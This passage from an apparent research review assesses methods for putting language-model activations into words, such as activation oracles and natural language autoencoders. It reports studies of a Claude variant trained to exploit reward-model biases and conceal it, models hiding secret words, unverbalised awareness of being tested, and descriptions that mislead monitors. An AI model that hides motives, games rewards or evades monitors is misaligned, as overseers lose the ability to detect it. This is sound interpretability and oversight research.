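"Lack" was one synonym for a word that meant "single-sentence". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" shortened its replies from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which closes 65% of the gap. It also reduced the median reply length of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. A human judging plausibility would reject "lack" as a word for brevity, even though it has much of the intended effect.

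Most synonyms did worse, and a comparison with the words from which training started suggests why:

| Trained property | Starting word | Synonyms offered | Gap closed by the best of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | accurate | exact, precise, accurate, identical | 57% |
| Frequent use of "like" | single | solitary, lone, isolated, single | 5% |
| Flattery | single | unmatched, unrivaled, uncommon, unique | 25% |
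| Wrong answers | single | small, tiny, little, mini | 24% |

These look more like synonyms of the starting word than of the property. Training seems to have changed the vector's effect but kept much of its apparent meaning. Similarly, Khashabi and colleagues' prompts could make a model perform one task while reading like a different one.

The success of the long descriptions also calls for some caution. The model answered twelve questions about each word, and Gemini summarised the answers. But each question came with a request for an answer of the trained type, so the replies could display the property as well as describe it. In one case, Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini simply noticed how often the replies used "like". The description for wrong answers closed 127% of the gap, partly because it included an instruction to reply with random words or strings of characters. Such replies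 are wrong, but a score for wrongness alone can't show whether they resemble the replies that the new word produces.

### Two checks on a description

When an algorithm has found a direction, there are no training examples to compare its description with. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) proposed two checks for descriptions of single neurons in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, and both apply equally well to directions.

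The first check is whether the description predicts when the neuron is active. It uses two measures:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{matching texts that activate it}}{\text{all matching texts}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{matching texts that activate it}}{\text{all texts that activate it}}$$

Huang and colleagues tested whether neurons in GPT-2 XL were active on text that fit their descriptions. They used 300 descriptions written by GPT-4, chosen from those with the highest scores under GPT-4's own evaluation. Precision was 0.64 and recall was 0.50. One neuron labeled "days of the week" was active for "Wednesday" but not for "Thursday", and it was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

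The original scores were high because the test was weak. It used only ten passages per neuron, five chosen because they activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron is active only for "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong, but five random passages will rarely contain "2001", so the test usually misses the error. Searching for texts that fit the label catches such errors.

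A sparse autoencoder measures the activity of its own features. For other directions, a researcher can take the dot product with each activation but has to choose a threshold. The results also depend on the choice of texts. Pepper and colleagues used one score to measure whether a label separates existing passages that activate a feature from passages that don't, and another to measure whether new text written from the label activates it. In an extreme case, one feature's broad label about explanations of software and technology scored 0.86 on the first and 0 on the second, while a label about the release history of Windows scored 0 and 1.00.

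The second check is whether changing the neuron changes the model's behaviour as the description implies. For a neuron labelled "years", Huang and colleagues gave the model a sentence such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced the neuron's value with the one it has when the sentence contains another year. If the neuron represents the year, the answer should change to match. They found little or no causal effect, even for the most confident descriptions. They suggest that single neurons may be the wrong unit because a network can spread a concept over many of them, so directions might work better.

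The equivalent test for a direction is to add it to the activations and check whether the output changes as described. The strength must again be chosen carefully, because at high strengths Lindsey's models produced text that was garbled or dominated by the concept. A shuffled control helps here too. A judge who sees the altered text should be able to pick the right description from a list that includes descriptions of other directions.

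A correct description of a feature may predict when the feature is active but not how it affects the model's output, or the reverse. For example, a feature might be active on opening brackets and make closing brackets more likely, in which case "opening brackets" would predict its activity and "closing brackets" its effect. Pepper and colleagues' two scores both concern activity, so they don't show whether the adapter's labels also describe the features' effects on the model's output.

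## Whose knowledge the description reports

If a reader model answers "dollar" when given an activation from a passage about the United States, the activation may have contained the currency, or it may have contained only the country and the reader supplied the currency from its own training. The usual scoring counts both as successes, but only the first would show that the target model had retrieved the fact.

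Li and colleagues tested the second possibility in a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They call information privileged if inspecting a model's internal states can reveal it but outside access, such as prompting, cannot. In their rival explanation for good readouts, the reader uses no privileged information. It recovers the input text from the activation, at least roughly, and then answers the question from its own knowledge.

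How much a correct answer is worth as evidence depends on how often the reader would be right anyway:

$$\text{odds afterwards} = \text{odds beforehand} \times \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{fact read from the target})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{fact supplied by the reader})}$$

Suppose the reader is right 64% of the time when it reads the answer from the target. If it would be right just as often by itself, a correct answer doesn't change the odds that the answer came from the target rather than from the reader. If it would be right only 2% of the time by itself, a correct answer multiplies those odds by 32.

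### Answering without the activation

In their first experiment, Li and colleagues used six attributes from earlier tests of Patchscopes, such as the currency of a country and the constellation of a star. They compared three ways of answering questions about these attributes. The first, Patchscopes, inserts a single activation into a copy of the target without further training. The second uses a trained reader, a copy of the target fine-tuned on questions and answers about activations, which receives the activations of every token. Pan and colleagues developed this method and call it Latent Interpretation Tuning. The third is an ordinary prompt containing the original passage and the question, but no activation.

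| Model | Text only | Patchscopes | Trained reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 68% | 27% | 61% |

Neither reader had a higher average than the ordinary prompt. Li and colleagues rightly conclude that the task doesn't require privileged information. Their argument that readers using such information should have beaten the ordinary prompt seems too strong. The reader is a copy of the target, so the text-only score also measures what the target knows, and a perfect report of that knowledge would also score about 64%. The benchmark therefore can't distinguish a reader that reports the target's knowledge from one that uses its own.

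Some answers do look like recovered text. One passage contained "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin", and the trained reader gave the country's official currency as "the New Zealand fifty-cent coin". When the researchers asked for the "monetary unit" instead, it correctly gave the New Zealand dollar. An answer can also come from the wording of the question. When the researchers wrote in the question that the currency must be the shekel, the reader's answer agreed.

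### Turning activations back into text

The rival explanation holds only if activations contain enough of the input. To test this, Li and colleagues trained separate models, called inverters, to reconstruct a passage from its activations at layer 15. They trained the inverters on 8.8 million passages from a web-search collection. An ordinary Llama then answered the attribute questions from the reconstruction alone.

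Reconstruction from the activations of every token was almost perfect, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, the measure of shared word sequences used earlier for captions. With only the last token's activation, the better inverter scored 13. It usually kept the passage's structure but lost the details. For example, "After moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005", and a release date of May 2 became September 23 of the same year.

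Averaged over the six attributes, the results were as follows.

| What the method receives | Reading the activation directly | Answering from reconstructed text |
|---|---|---|
| Every token at layer 15 | 61% (trained reader) | 64% |
| One token at layer 15 | 10% (Patchscopes, inserted at the first layer) | about 30% |

Inversion outperformed the readers on average under these matched conditions, but not on every attribute, although Li and colleagues say it always did. The trained reader scored 68% against inversion's 58% on athletes' positions, and 83% against 76% on their sports. Patchscopes also does better when it may try every layer of the reader.

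The reconstructions from a single token were poor, but they still gave the right answer almost a third of the time. Many questions can be answered by knowing only what kind of thing the subject is. If the inverter replaces one basketball player with another, "basketball" is still correct. The scores fit this explanation, since answers from these reconstructions were right for 49% of the sports but only 5% of the constellations, where the answer depends on the particular star.

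This experiment shows that a reader could succeed by recovering the text, but not that any reader does so. The inverters had millions of examples to learn from, while Patchscopes isn't trained for the task. The case against the trained reader is stronger, because it gets the activations of all tokens, and the text can be almost fully recovered from those. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* uses inversion as its method. Its inverter writes a text from the activation without seeing any question, so a leading question can't influence the text.

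A concept vector such as an image classifier's class vector or a sparse autoencoder feature doesn't come from one passage, so there is no input text to recover. But Pepper and colleagues made their topic vectors from prompts that named the topic the reader had to identify. This is acceptable if the aim is to name the vector, but if the reader goes on to describe the topic, the extra facts may come from its own knowledge and not from the vector.

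### Invented people

The third experiment gives the target knowledge that the reader lacks. Li and colleagues invented 72 people and gave each a country, a sport, a board game, and a favourite food, drink and kind of music. Language models wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, and the researchers fine-tuned the target on these texts. They then gave the target "My name is" followed by a person's name, and had the reader complete phrases such as "The favorite food of x", with the target's activation in place of "x". The dataset, PersonaQA, has three versions.

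- In the first version, the facts fit the name. Mohammad Aziz is from Pakistan, plays cricket and eats biryani.
- PersonaQA-Shuffled reassigns the facts. Mohammad Aziz is now from France, and he likes skiing and Argentine barbecue.
- In PersonaQA-Fantasy, the names and the facts are both made up. Gravos Brixuna is from Veloria and plays Zephyrball.

The average scores over the six attributes for Llama were:

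| Version | Name in an ordinary prompt | Patchscopes | Trained reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that fit the name | 15% | 23% | 33% |
| Shuffled facts | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| Fantasy facts | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The reader was evidently guessing the country from the name, although the first row alone would look like modest success. The reader had never seen these people, yet it gave the right country in 72% of cases with Llama and 100% with Ministral as both target and reader. After shuffling, these figures fell to 3% for Llama and 1% for Ministral.

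Patchscopes kept some of its score after shuffling, mostly on sports (24%) and board games (27%). To test whether this was luck, Li and colleagues gave an ordinary Llama 32 attempts at each question without any activation, the same number Patchscopes gets from the reader's 32 layers. The ordinary Llama scored 19% on both attributes. They add that this Llama often reached its 20-token limit before answering, so most or all of the remaining gap may not come from the activations.

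Following one person through the possible outcomes shows what each answer would mean. Suppose the researcher asks for the country.

| What the models learned | Answer | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| The target learned that Mohammad Aziz is from France | "France" | The activation, or a lucky guess |
| The same | "Pakistan" | An association with the name |
| The target learned that Gravos Brixuna is from Veloria | "Veloria" | The activation |
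| The same | "Italy" | The reader's guess |
| Only the reader learned that he is from Veloria | "Veloria" | The reader's own training |

"Veloria" is the correct answer about Gravos Brixuna in both rows where it appears, but in the last row it describes the target incorrectly.

The mistaken answer "Pakistan" was typical. Li and colleagues compared the trained reader's answers about the shuffled target with the original countries, and 94% matched. They take this as evidence that the reader relied on its own knowledge instead of the target's. But the target is also a Llama model and had associated such names with countries before the fine-tuning. Its activation may still encode "Pakistan" alongside, or instead of, the newly learned "France". If so, the reader's answer would describe the activation accurately and be wrong only about what the target had been taught. The fantasy version avoids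 this ambiguity because neither model has any earlier association with Gravos Brixuna.

### When the reader knows more than the target

Li and colleagues then reversed the setup. They made a larger fantasy world with 200 people and at most ten possible answers per attribute, and trained a reader on the facts about 160 of those people. In one test, the target had also been trained on the facts. In the other, the target was an ordinary Llama that had never encountered this world. A faithful reader should score zero in the second test, because the target has no information about this world to report.

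| Method | Target knows the facts | Target doesn't know them |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes, average | 35% | 37% |
| Patchscopes, range over attributes | 18–47% | 24–50% |
| Trained reader, average | 24% | 27% |
| Trained reader, range over attributes | 15–33% | 12–45% |

This comparison is probably the strongest evidence in the study, because the reader's scores hardly depended on whether the target had learned anything about the people. The comparison is a little rough, since the first test used people the reader had not been trained on, while the second seems to have included people it had. Patchscopes could also reach such scores by guessing from the list, since it had ten possible answers and 32 layers to try. But the trained reader gives a single answer, so guessing would score about 10%. Its 27% suggests that it identified some of the names and used what it had learned about them.

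In a related test with similar results, Li and colleagues had the reader describe people from the shuffled version, using activations from the first ten layers. An ordinary Llama reader was right in only 2–3% of cases, whether or not the target had learned the shuffled facts. When both models had learned them, accuracy rose to up to 35%. They don't report results for the case where only the reader had learned the facts, so this test can't show whether the target contributed to the 35%.

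A reader from a different model family would make it easier to separate the two sources, because it wouldn't share the target's weights. Li and colleagues tried this with Llama as the target and Ministral as the reader. The trained reader's average fell from 64% to about 8%. When asked about a Vietnamese battalion, it gave the country of origin of "the new species of butterfly" as Australia. Patchscopes, which used a fitted map between the models and a single pair of layers, averaged about 8%, compared with 12% within the Llama family, and both scores are too low to be of much use. The Ministral reader did better on questions that resembled its training, such as how an assistant would express itself, so some information had crossed between the families. Li and colleagues acknowledge that better training might have helped.

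### Whether the facts were there to be read

The score on the fantasy version may be zero either because the reader failed to read the activation or because the activation did not contain the fact.

The target had learned most of the facts. When Li and colleagues prompted it with the beginning of a sentence, it got between 50% (board games) and 92% (music) of the answer tokens right. Before fine-tuning, it scored zero on every attribute. They report this check only for the fantasy versions, so it is less clear how well the target had learned the shuffled facts.

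But a model's weights can store a fact that its activations don't represent at every moment. The model may retrieve someone's favourite food only when the text makes it relevant, and "My name is Gravos Brixuna" doesn't mention food. The readers also received activations only from layers 1 to 15 of 32, and the scores for Patchscopes and the trained reader are averages over those layers. Any fact that the target first retrieves after layer 15 would be missing from all of them.

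To check whether the facts were present, Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on activations from layer 15 in the larger fantasy world. It was right in 18% to 38% of cases. The comparison with what the target could recall is striking:

| Attribute | Target's own recall | Probe | Trained reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 20% | 18% | 20% |
| Food | 91% | 38% | 25% |
| Drink | 78% | 30% | 33% |
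| Music | 79% | 20% | 23% |
| Sport | 97% | 25% | 15% |
| Board game | 79% | 20% | 28% |

The target could recall the sports almost perfectly, but the probe found them in only a quarter of cases. Guessing among ten equally common answers would be right 10% of the time. The probe was tested on only 40 people, so a score of 18% is seven correct answers, and guessing would get seven or more about one time in ten. The activation clearly contained some information about food. It may have contained little or none about several other attributes, in which case failing to read them out would not show a flaw in the reader.

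The probe was too weak to settle the matter. It learned from 160 activations of 4,096 numbers each, and the fitting procedure ran for only five iterations, so a better probe might have found more. The country row has a further problem because the target had hardly learned the countries.

The fantasy version also has a vocabulary problem. A reader that has never encountered "Zephyrball" would have to spell out an unknown word from a vector, and might fail even if the vector represented the sport clearly. Teaching the reader about other people from the same world raised its scores from zero, as would be expected if it had only learned the list of possible answers. The shuffled version is a fairer test in this respect because all its answers are ordinary words.

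Another limitation is that the facts in PersonaQA aren't "privileged" by Li and colleagues' own definition, because anyone can learn where Gravos Brixuna comes from by prompting the fine-tuned target. PersonaQA tests a slightly different question, whether a description comes from the target or from the reader. The limitation is probably unavoidable, because a researcher needs another way to get the right answer in order to score the readout.

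In one test in the appendix, a small amount of information did come from the target. The prompt listed a person's shuffled attributes and ended with "Their name is". A reader trained only on the original facts gave part of the correct name in up to 14% of cases when it read late layers of a target trained on the shuffled facts, and in none when it read a target trained on the original facts. The reader was the same in both cases, so the difference must have come from the activations. Li and colleagues attribute it to shared parameters, because the target was already about to produce the first name and the reader only had to finish the computation. That explanation seems right, but the name still came from the target. As they point out, the logit lens could recover it more simply.

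These objections weaken the claim that readers can't report the target's knowledge, but a correct answer is still no evidence of reading the target if the reader could have given the same answer without it. This more basic point follows from the odds formula and holds for models of any size, although all the experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters.

### Later tests

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) came closest to a replication in *Activation Oracles*, rebuilding the shuffled version with 100 people because the original data weren't public. On open models with up to 70 billion parameters, an untrained copy of the target gave about 5% correct answers, while readers trained more broadly than those of Li and colleagues gave about 14%. On Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, trained readers reached 35%. Text recovery can't explain these gains, because the input contained only a name.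 Some of the improvement could still come from better guessing, since a trained reader is more likely to give a short, plausible answer. Running the same reader on a target that had never learned the facts would measure this.

Karvonen and colleagues also found that the targets' knowledge was brittle. The fine-tuned models answered over 80% of open questions about the invented people correctly, but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts. The researchers suggest that the activations may not encode the facts robustly, which supports the doubt that there was much for a reader to find.

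Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tested text recovery more directly by keeping the text fixed and changing what came before it. They gave the target, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, maths problems that were either complete or lacked a necessary detail. They found 54 neutral fragments, such as "No, because it's a", that could occur in its reasoning about either kind of problem. For 53 of the 54, the trained reader gave the same answer about whether information was missing, whichever kind of problem the fragment followed.

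This result is open to the same objection as PersonaQA, because the target may not have represented the missing information at those tokens. Identical verdicts in the missing-information test could also hide a difference in the probabilities behind them. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen readers often answer "no" by default. On a test of whether the target was flattering the user, one reader's verdicts were right 50% of the time, no better than chance, but the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" separated flattering from non-flattering cases with an AUROC of 0.83.

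In another experiment, Jakkli and colleagues asked the trained reader why the target was about to abandon a line of reasoning. About 10% of its answers were both correct and specific. When the researchers removed the cases that a language model could solve from the preceding text alone, about 5% remained, or roughly 100 answers out of 2,300. So perhaps half of the apparent successes could have come from the text. The other half is better evidence that the reader was reading the target, although a stronger text-only model might have solved some of those cases.

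The researchers also found a clear case of knowledge shared between reader and target. Qwen models contain knowledge of politically sensitive events such as the Tiananmen Square protests but avoid discussing them. When the trained reader revealed what the target was withholding, the researchers couldn't tell whether this came from the activations, because the reader was also a fine-tuned Qwen. An ordinary Qwen given only the transcript did about as well. On some prompts, the trained reader revealed more when it received no activations, apparently because fine-tuning had loosened its restrictions.

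To reduce text recovery, Bauer and colleagues changed the training questions. They had a language model split the target's written reasoning in two and ask a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. The reader then receives activations from the first part only. This prevents the reader from simply recovering the text and finding the answer there, but a capable reader might still predict the second part from the first, so a text-only comparison is still needed.

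Li and colleagues conclude that a reader may need the same training data as its target, but a test with secret words suggests that this can backfire. The post *When activation oracles learn not to read* describes models fine-tuned to give hints about a word without saying it, and readers trained on top of those models. A reader built on a given model very rarely recovered that model's own word. The related paper, *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), distinguishes what an activation represents from what a particular reader can put into words. A reader that shares the target's training may represent the right word and still be unable to output it.

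## What training the decoder adds

A copy of the target model can put some inserted vectors into words, although its training never included such vectors or showed it what kind of answer to give. Further training can supply both the vectors and example answers, so a higher test score could mean that the model has learned to interpret activations, or only that it has learned to give short answers of the expected type. The small fitted adapter, which left the language model frozen, raised the same doubt. *DeViL* (2023), the equivalent for vision models, also keeps its language model frozen and trains a translator in front of it. The methods that now get the most attention train the language model itself.

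### Questions with planted answers

Training a decoder requires activations paired with correct descriptions, and such pairs are not readily available. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) created them by putting a known instruction, such as to act like a pirate, in front of an ordinary message. They had a GPT model write questions and answers about the instruction. They then ran the target model on the combined prompt, inserted the resulting activations into a copy of the target, and fine-tuned the copy to produce the written answers. In some examples the copy receives activations from the message only, so it has to infer the instruction from its effect on the activations of later tokens.

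*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says this training addresses the main weakness of Patchscopes, which is that it feeds a model vectors unlike those the model learned from. The review questions how well the learned mapping generalises.

Another weakness of the labels is that they record what the researchers put into the prompt, which may differ from how the target interpreted it. If the target ignores half of an instruction, training still rewards the decoder for reporting all of it. *LatentQA* reports that its decoder beat probes at uncovering hidden system prompts and at extracting facts about a subject, but a decoder could do both by recovering the input text. Li and colleagues raised this alternative explanation.

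### Activation oracles

Karvonen and colleagues wanted to build a reader, which they call an activation oracle, that could answer any question about any activation. They trained it on about a million examples. Roughly 64,000 came from Pan and colleagues' data, and 336,000 were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive. In the remaining 600,000, the reader had to predict the words just before or after the tokens whose activations it received.

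The last task, word prediction, needs no labels, so researchers can make as many examples as they like. It also trains the reader to recover text from activations, the shortcut that complicates every test of a reader. Bauer and colleagues count it among the weak parts of the recipe. But when Karvonen and colleagues kept the total at 400,000 examples and used 60% of them for word prediction, the reader improved on most tests, including some whose answers do not appear in the text.

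They also changed how a vector enters the reader. After the reader's second layer, they add the vector $v$ to the activation $h$ that the reader has computed at the placeholder:

$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The formula scales $v$ to the length of $h$, so nobody has to choose a strength for each new vector. It also keeps the placeholder's activation, which should help with bare directions. Pan and colleagues overwrote this activation. When Karvonen and colleagues tried overwriting it at this layer, the activations at those positions grew 100,000 times longer during training.

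The researchers' most informative test uses twenty copies of Gemma 2 9B, each fine-tuned to give hints about one secret word without ever saying it. They ask the target for its word, get a harmless reply, and then ask the reader what the word is. The reader was trained on activations from the original Gemma, so it never learned the secret words, and the prompts don't contain them. It named the right word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. Guessing from a list of the twenty words would be right 5% of the time, and the reader wasn't given that list. It can't get these answers by recovering text from the prompt, so a good share of them must come from the target's internal state.

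The results on PersonaQA's invented people are weaker, about 14% for open models, possibly because the two tests differ in what the activations contain. A model that is about to give hints about the moon needs some representation of the moon, while a name alone may not lead a model to retrieve the person's favourite drink. However, the Llama and Qwen readers did better than the fine-tuned targets themselves on yes-or-no questions about the invented people, which suggests they were really reading the activations.

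Other gains seem to come more from practice at answering questions. On seven kinds of yes-or-no question left out of training, untrained copies of the target model scored near chance, probably because they are sensitive to the prompt's format, Karvonen and colleagues think. If so, much of the trained decoder's lead on these questions has little to do with interpreting activations better.

The choice of input can matter as much as the training. A reader trained only on Pan and colleagues' data identified 4.4% of the secret words from the activations of the whole prompt, but 21.6% from the activation of one well-chosen token. Training on the full mixture improved whole-prompt results by as much. But a researcher without known answers to check against can't easily tell which token to use.

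Karvonen and colleagues also tested their reader on differences between activations, which are closer to the concept vectors of the original conjecture. They fine-tuned models on narrow bad advice, such as risky investments, and subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the same harmless prompt. An AI agent read the resulting descriptions and guessed what the fine-tuning had been about. The existing method for this task combines Patchscopes with steering and takes roughly 100 runs to tune its strength. Both methods averaged 2 out of 5, the score for naming the right domain. Higher scores required noticing that the model was misaligned, but most of these models barely were, so the tie may only reflect the ceiling of the test. Training the reader removed the need for tuning, but this test gives no sign that it made the descriptions more accurate. The reader's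 performance is still respectable, given that it had never trained on differences.

### Whether a model explains itself best

All these readers begin as copies of their targets, so they use the same activation coordinates but also have the target's knowledge. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* compared such readers with readers built from a different model. The readers learned to describe sparse autoencoder features and to predict how the output changes when a researcher replaces one activation with another, a method called activation patching. According to Karvonen and colleagues' summary, models explained their own computations better than a different model could, although readers could also interpret activations from other models.

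The patching task has unusually good labels, because anyone can run the intervention and see what happens. A correct prediction therefore describes what the target actually does, which a correct answer about a planted instruction may not. But the advantage of self-explanation has at least two possible sources. A copy of the target may have some access to its own workings that another model lacks, or it may simply not need to translate from another model's coordinates. Performance dropped steeply when Li and colleagues paired a Llama target with a trained Ministral reader, which fits either account. A useful test would be to give the foreign model much more training. If the gap closed, translation would be the likelier explanation.

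### Training a description by rebuilding the vector

Question-and-answer training can cover only what researchers already know to be in a prompt. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoid this limit by checking the text against the activation itself. A full description of an activation should contain enough information to rebuild it. They use two language models, both derived from the target model. A "verbalizer" turns the activation into text, and a "reconstructor" turns the text back into an activation.

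1. The target reads ordinary text, and the researchers record its activation at one layer, usually about two thirds of the way up. They scale it to length 1.
2. The verbalizer receives the activation, multiplied by a constant, in place of a token's embedding. It writes a description of under 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor reads only the description. It is a copy of the target cut off at the recorded layer, with a fitted linear map and offset at the end.
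4. The researchers compare the rebuilt vector with the original. They adjust the reconstructor by ordinary regression and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions that led to a small error more likely.

With $h$ for the activation, $z$ for the description and $R$ for the reconstructor, the training minimises

$$L = \text{average of } \lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2$$

They report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

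$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{L}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation, so the measure works like the R² of the aligner.

Training can't start from plain copies of the target. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an untrained verbalizer wrote nonsense because it had never received a middle-layer activation as an embedding. So they first had Claude Opus 4.5 read text snippets and summarize what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They fine-tuned the verbalizer to produce these summaries from activations and the reconstructor to produce activations from the summaries. This warm start gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

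The descriptions also became more informative. On five tests with known answers, scores rose during training for all three Claude models, though sometimes only a little. On a classification test, the verbalizer for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%. The researchers say a language model that simply read the input would probably do well on all five tests. The tests can therefore compare stages of training, but they can't show that the method finds anything that isn't evident from the input.

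Editing the descriptions gives better evidence. When Opus 4.6 writes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", the description at the line break mentions a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, converted both versions back into vectors, and added the difference between them to the model's activation. With strong enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the steering succeeded only about half the time. The vector might also simply promote the word "mouse", a problem that a second experiment avoids. In that experiment, a system prompt hinted that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus 4.6 gave even numbers although the user had asked for odd ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced a vector that made odd answers more common than a random vector did, even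 though the edit didn't change the words "odd" and "even".

The researchers could also test claims about the model's beliefs by changing the situation. On 10 of 16 evaluations, descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations mentioned in more than 5% of transcripts that it was being tested, and on 7 of those 10 its written answers never did. Mentions of testing in the descriptions generally became rarer when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. Two of 50 transcripts of real coding work were flagged, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

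### The audit

The practical test was an audit of a Claude Haiku 3.5 variant with a hidden motive. Its training data included a made-up academic study listing 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the variant to exploit 47 of the biases and hide that it was doing so. An AI agent then had to find the root cause of the variant's behavior.

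Agents with the verbalizer could succeed without seeing any of the variant's training data, which the researchers had not reliably observed with earlier tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and found descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias. Some descriptions named the fictitious study. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The verbalizer also raised the success rate of agents that could search all of the training data, which tended to look in data from later stages. But when agents could search only the first-stage data, which contained the fictitious study, searching alone worked well and adding the verbalizer did not help.

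It is less clear where the verbalizer got its information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built it from the misaligned variant itself, so its weights already contained information about the fake study before it read any activations. They acknowledge this and describe the training as drawing out knowledge already in the model. Whether the information came from the activation or from the verbalizer's weights hardly matters to an auditor, but it matters a great deal for faithfulness, because a verbalizer trained on the study may mention it whenever the input is a chocolate recipe. Verbalizers trained at a later layer named individual biases but did not mention reward models, which suggests that the activation does contribute. Giving the same verbalizer activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would test this more directly.

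### Invented details

The descriptions contain many false statements about the input. For a text on Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentions. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, quotes accuracy rates for Opus 4.6: 64% for claims about the theme of the text, 28% for claims about particular people or things, and 24% for claims about details.

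Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens, which are more often true. When they deleted claims one at a time, removing a true claim damaged the reconstruction more on average than removing a false one, but the effect was too noisy to check any single claim. They observe that the rate of false claims stays roughly flat during reinforcement learning, which makes it less likely that the rewards directly encourage invention, but concede that the verbalizer could infer things that the activation doesn't encode. Their figures cover only statements about the input, which anyone can check, and nobody knows the error rate for statements about what the model believes or intends.

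### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

The objective rewards any text that the reconstructor can decode. Suppose the verbalizer and reconstructor work perfectly, and someone swaps "cat" and "dog" in everything the verbalizer writes. If the reconstructor makes the opposite swap before decoding, the rebuilt vectors are the same as before and so is the error. More generally, for any one-to-one recoding $\pi$ of the texts,

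$$R\big(\pi^{-1}(\pi(z))\big) = R(z)$$

so the error can't distinguish a true description from a consistent code. Only the warm start and a penalty that keeps the verbalizer close to its earlier behaviour hold the text to ordinary English. In early runs without the warm start, some descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the FVE went up. The finished verbalizers seem to have avoided private codes, since paraphrasing their descriptions or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly.

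A description can be ordinary English and still be false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests this by training two autoencoders on the same small model, Qwen 2.5 7B. One started from normal summaries and the other from summaries in which Claude was told to make every statement false. Another Claude model then judged whether the claims fit the text.

| | Normal start | False start |
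|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims that fit the text, before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims that fit the text, after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders ended with nearly the same reconstruction score, although more than 99% of the second one's claims were wrong. Reinforcement learning made the normal one's claims less accurate. The exact rates may not carry over, because this is a small model trained on only 20,000 documents, and even its normal autoencoder is far less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6. But the Opus 4.6 autoencoder had a lower FVE than the normal one, 0.61 against 0.70, so the score doesn't rank autoencoders by truthfulness either.

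Part of the explanation is that the reward depends heavily on identifying the snippet's last token. Claude nearly always quoted the last word correctly even when told to lie, and an autoencoder trained only on the paragraph about the last token reached an FVE of 0.67. The other paragraphs can therefore add very little, and errors in them barely lower the reward. A false claim may even help if it varies with the input. For example, if the verbalizer invents a Portuguese fishing village whenever the text is about textiles, the reconstructor can use the village to infer the topic. By contrast, when the researchers added the same sentence about destroying Carthage to every summary, reinforcement learning removed it within 100 steps, because a sentence that never changes carries no information about the input.

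Chalnev independently developed a very similar method called cycle consistency, in which converting a vector to text and back should return the original vector. His reader's descriptions were specific enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases, but the texts were mostly guesses about the context. The descriptions therefore carry a lot of information, but much of it can be recovered only by using the reconstructor.

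### Telling a true description from a close rival

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, distinguishes two abilities that a reconstruction score does not separate. Identification, which training rewards, means matching a description to its activation rather than to an unrelated one. Discrimination means telling a true description of an activation from a false one that differs only slightly, which is what someone monitoring a model needs to do.

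One test used the reconstructor as a stand-in for a human monitor. The reconstructor turned each candidate description into a vector, and the test picked the candidate whose vector was closest to the real activation. When the alternatives described activations from other conversations, the test picked the right description in all 320 comparisons. When the alternatives were fluent descriptions with one claim altered, it picked the right one 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points. That is about one and a half standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing, so the reconstructor may be unable to detect such changes at all. A paraphrase by an unrelated model barely changed the rebuilt vector, so the descriptions probably don't rely on a private code.

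The result comes from one released autoencoder and only 35 cases. Denamganaï also treats the verbalizer's own description as the true one. Since these descriptions contain many false details, some of the comparisons may have been between two false claims, and the reconstructor would not systematically favor either, which would push the score towards 50%. Even so, one would expect the objective to produce only a small advantage, because changing "laptop" to "phone" in a long description hardly moves the rebuilt vector. Denamganaï suggests adding such close alternatives to the training, so that the verbalizer is rewarded for ruling them out.

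### Describing differences

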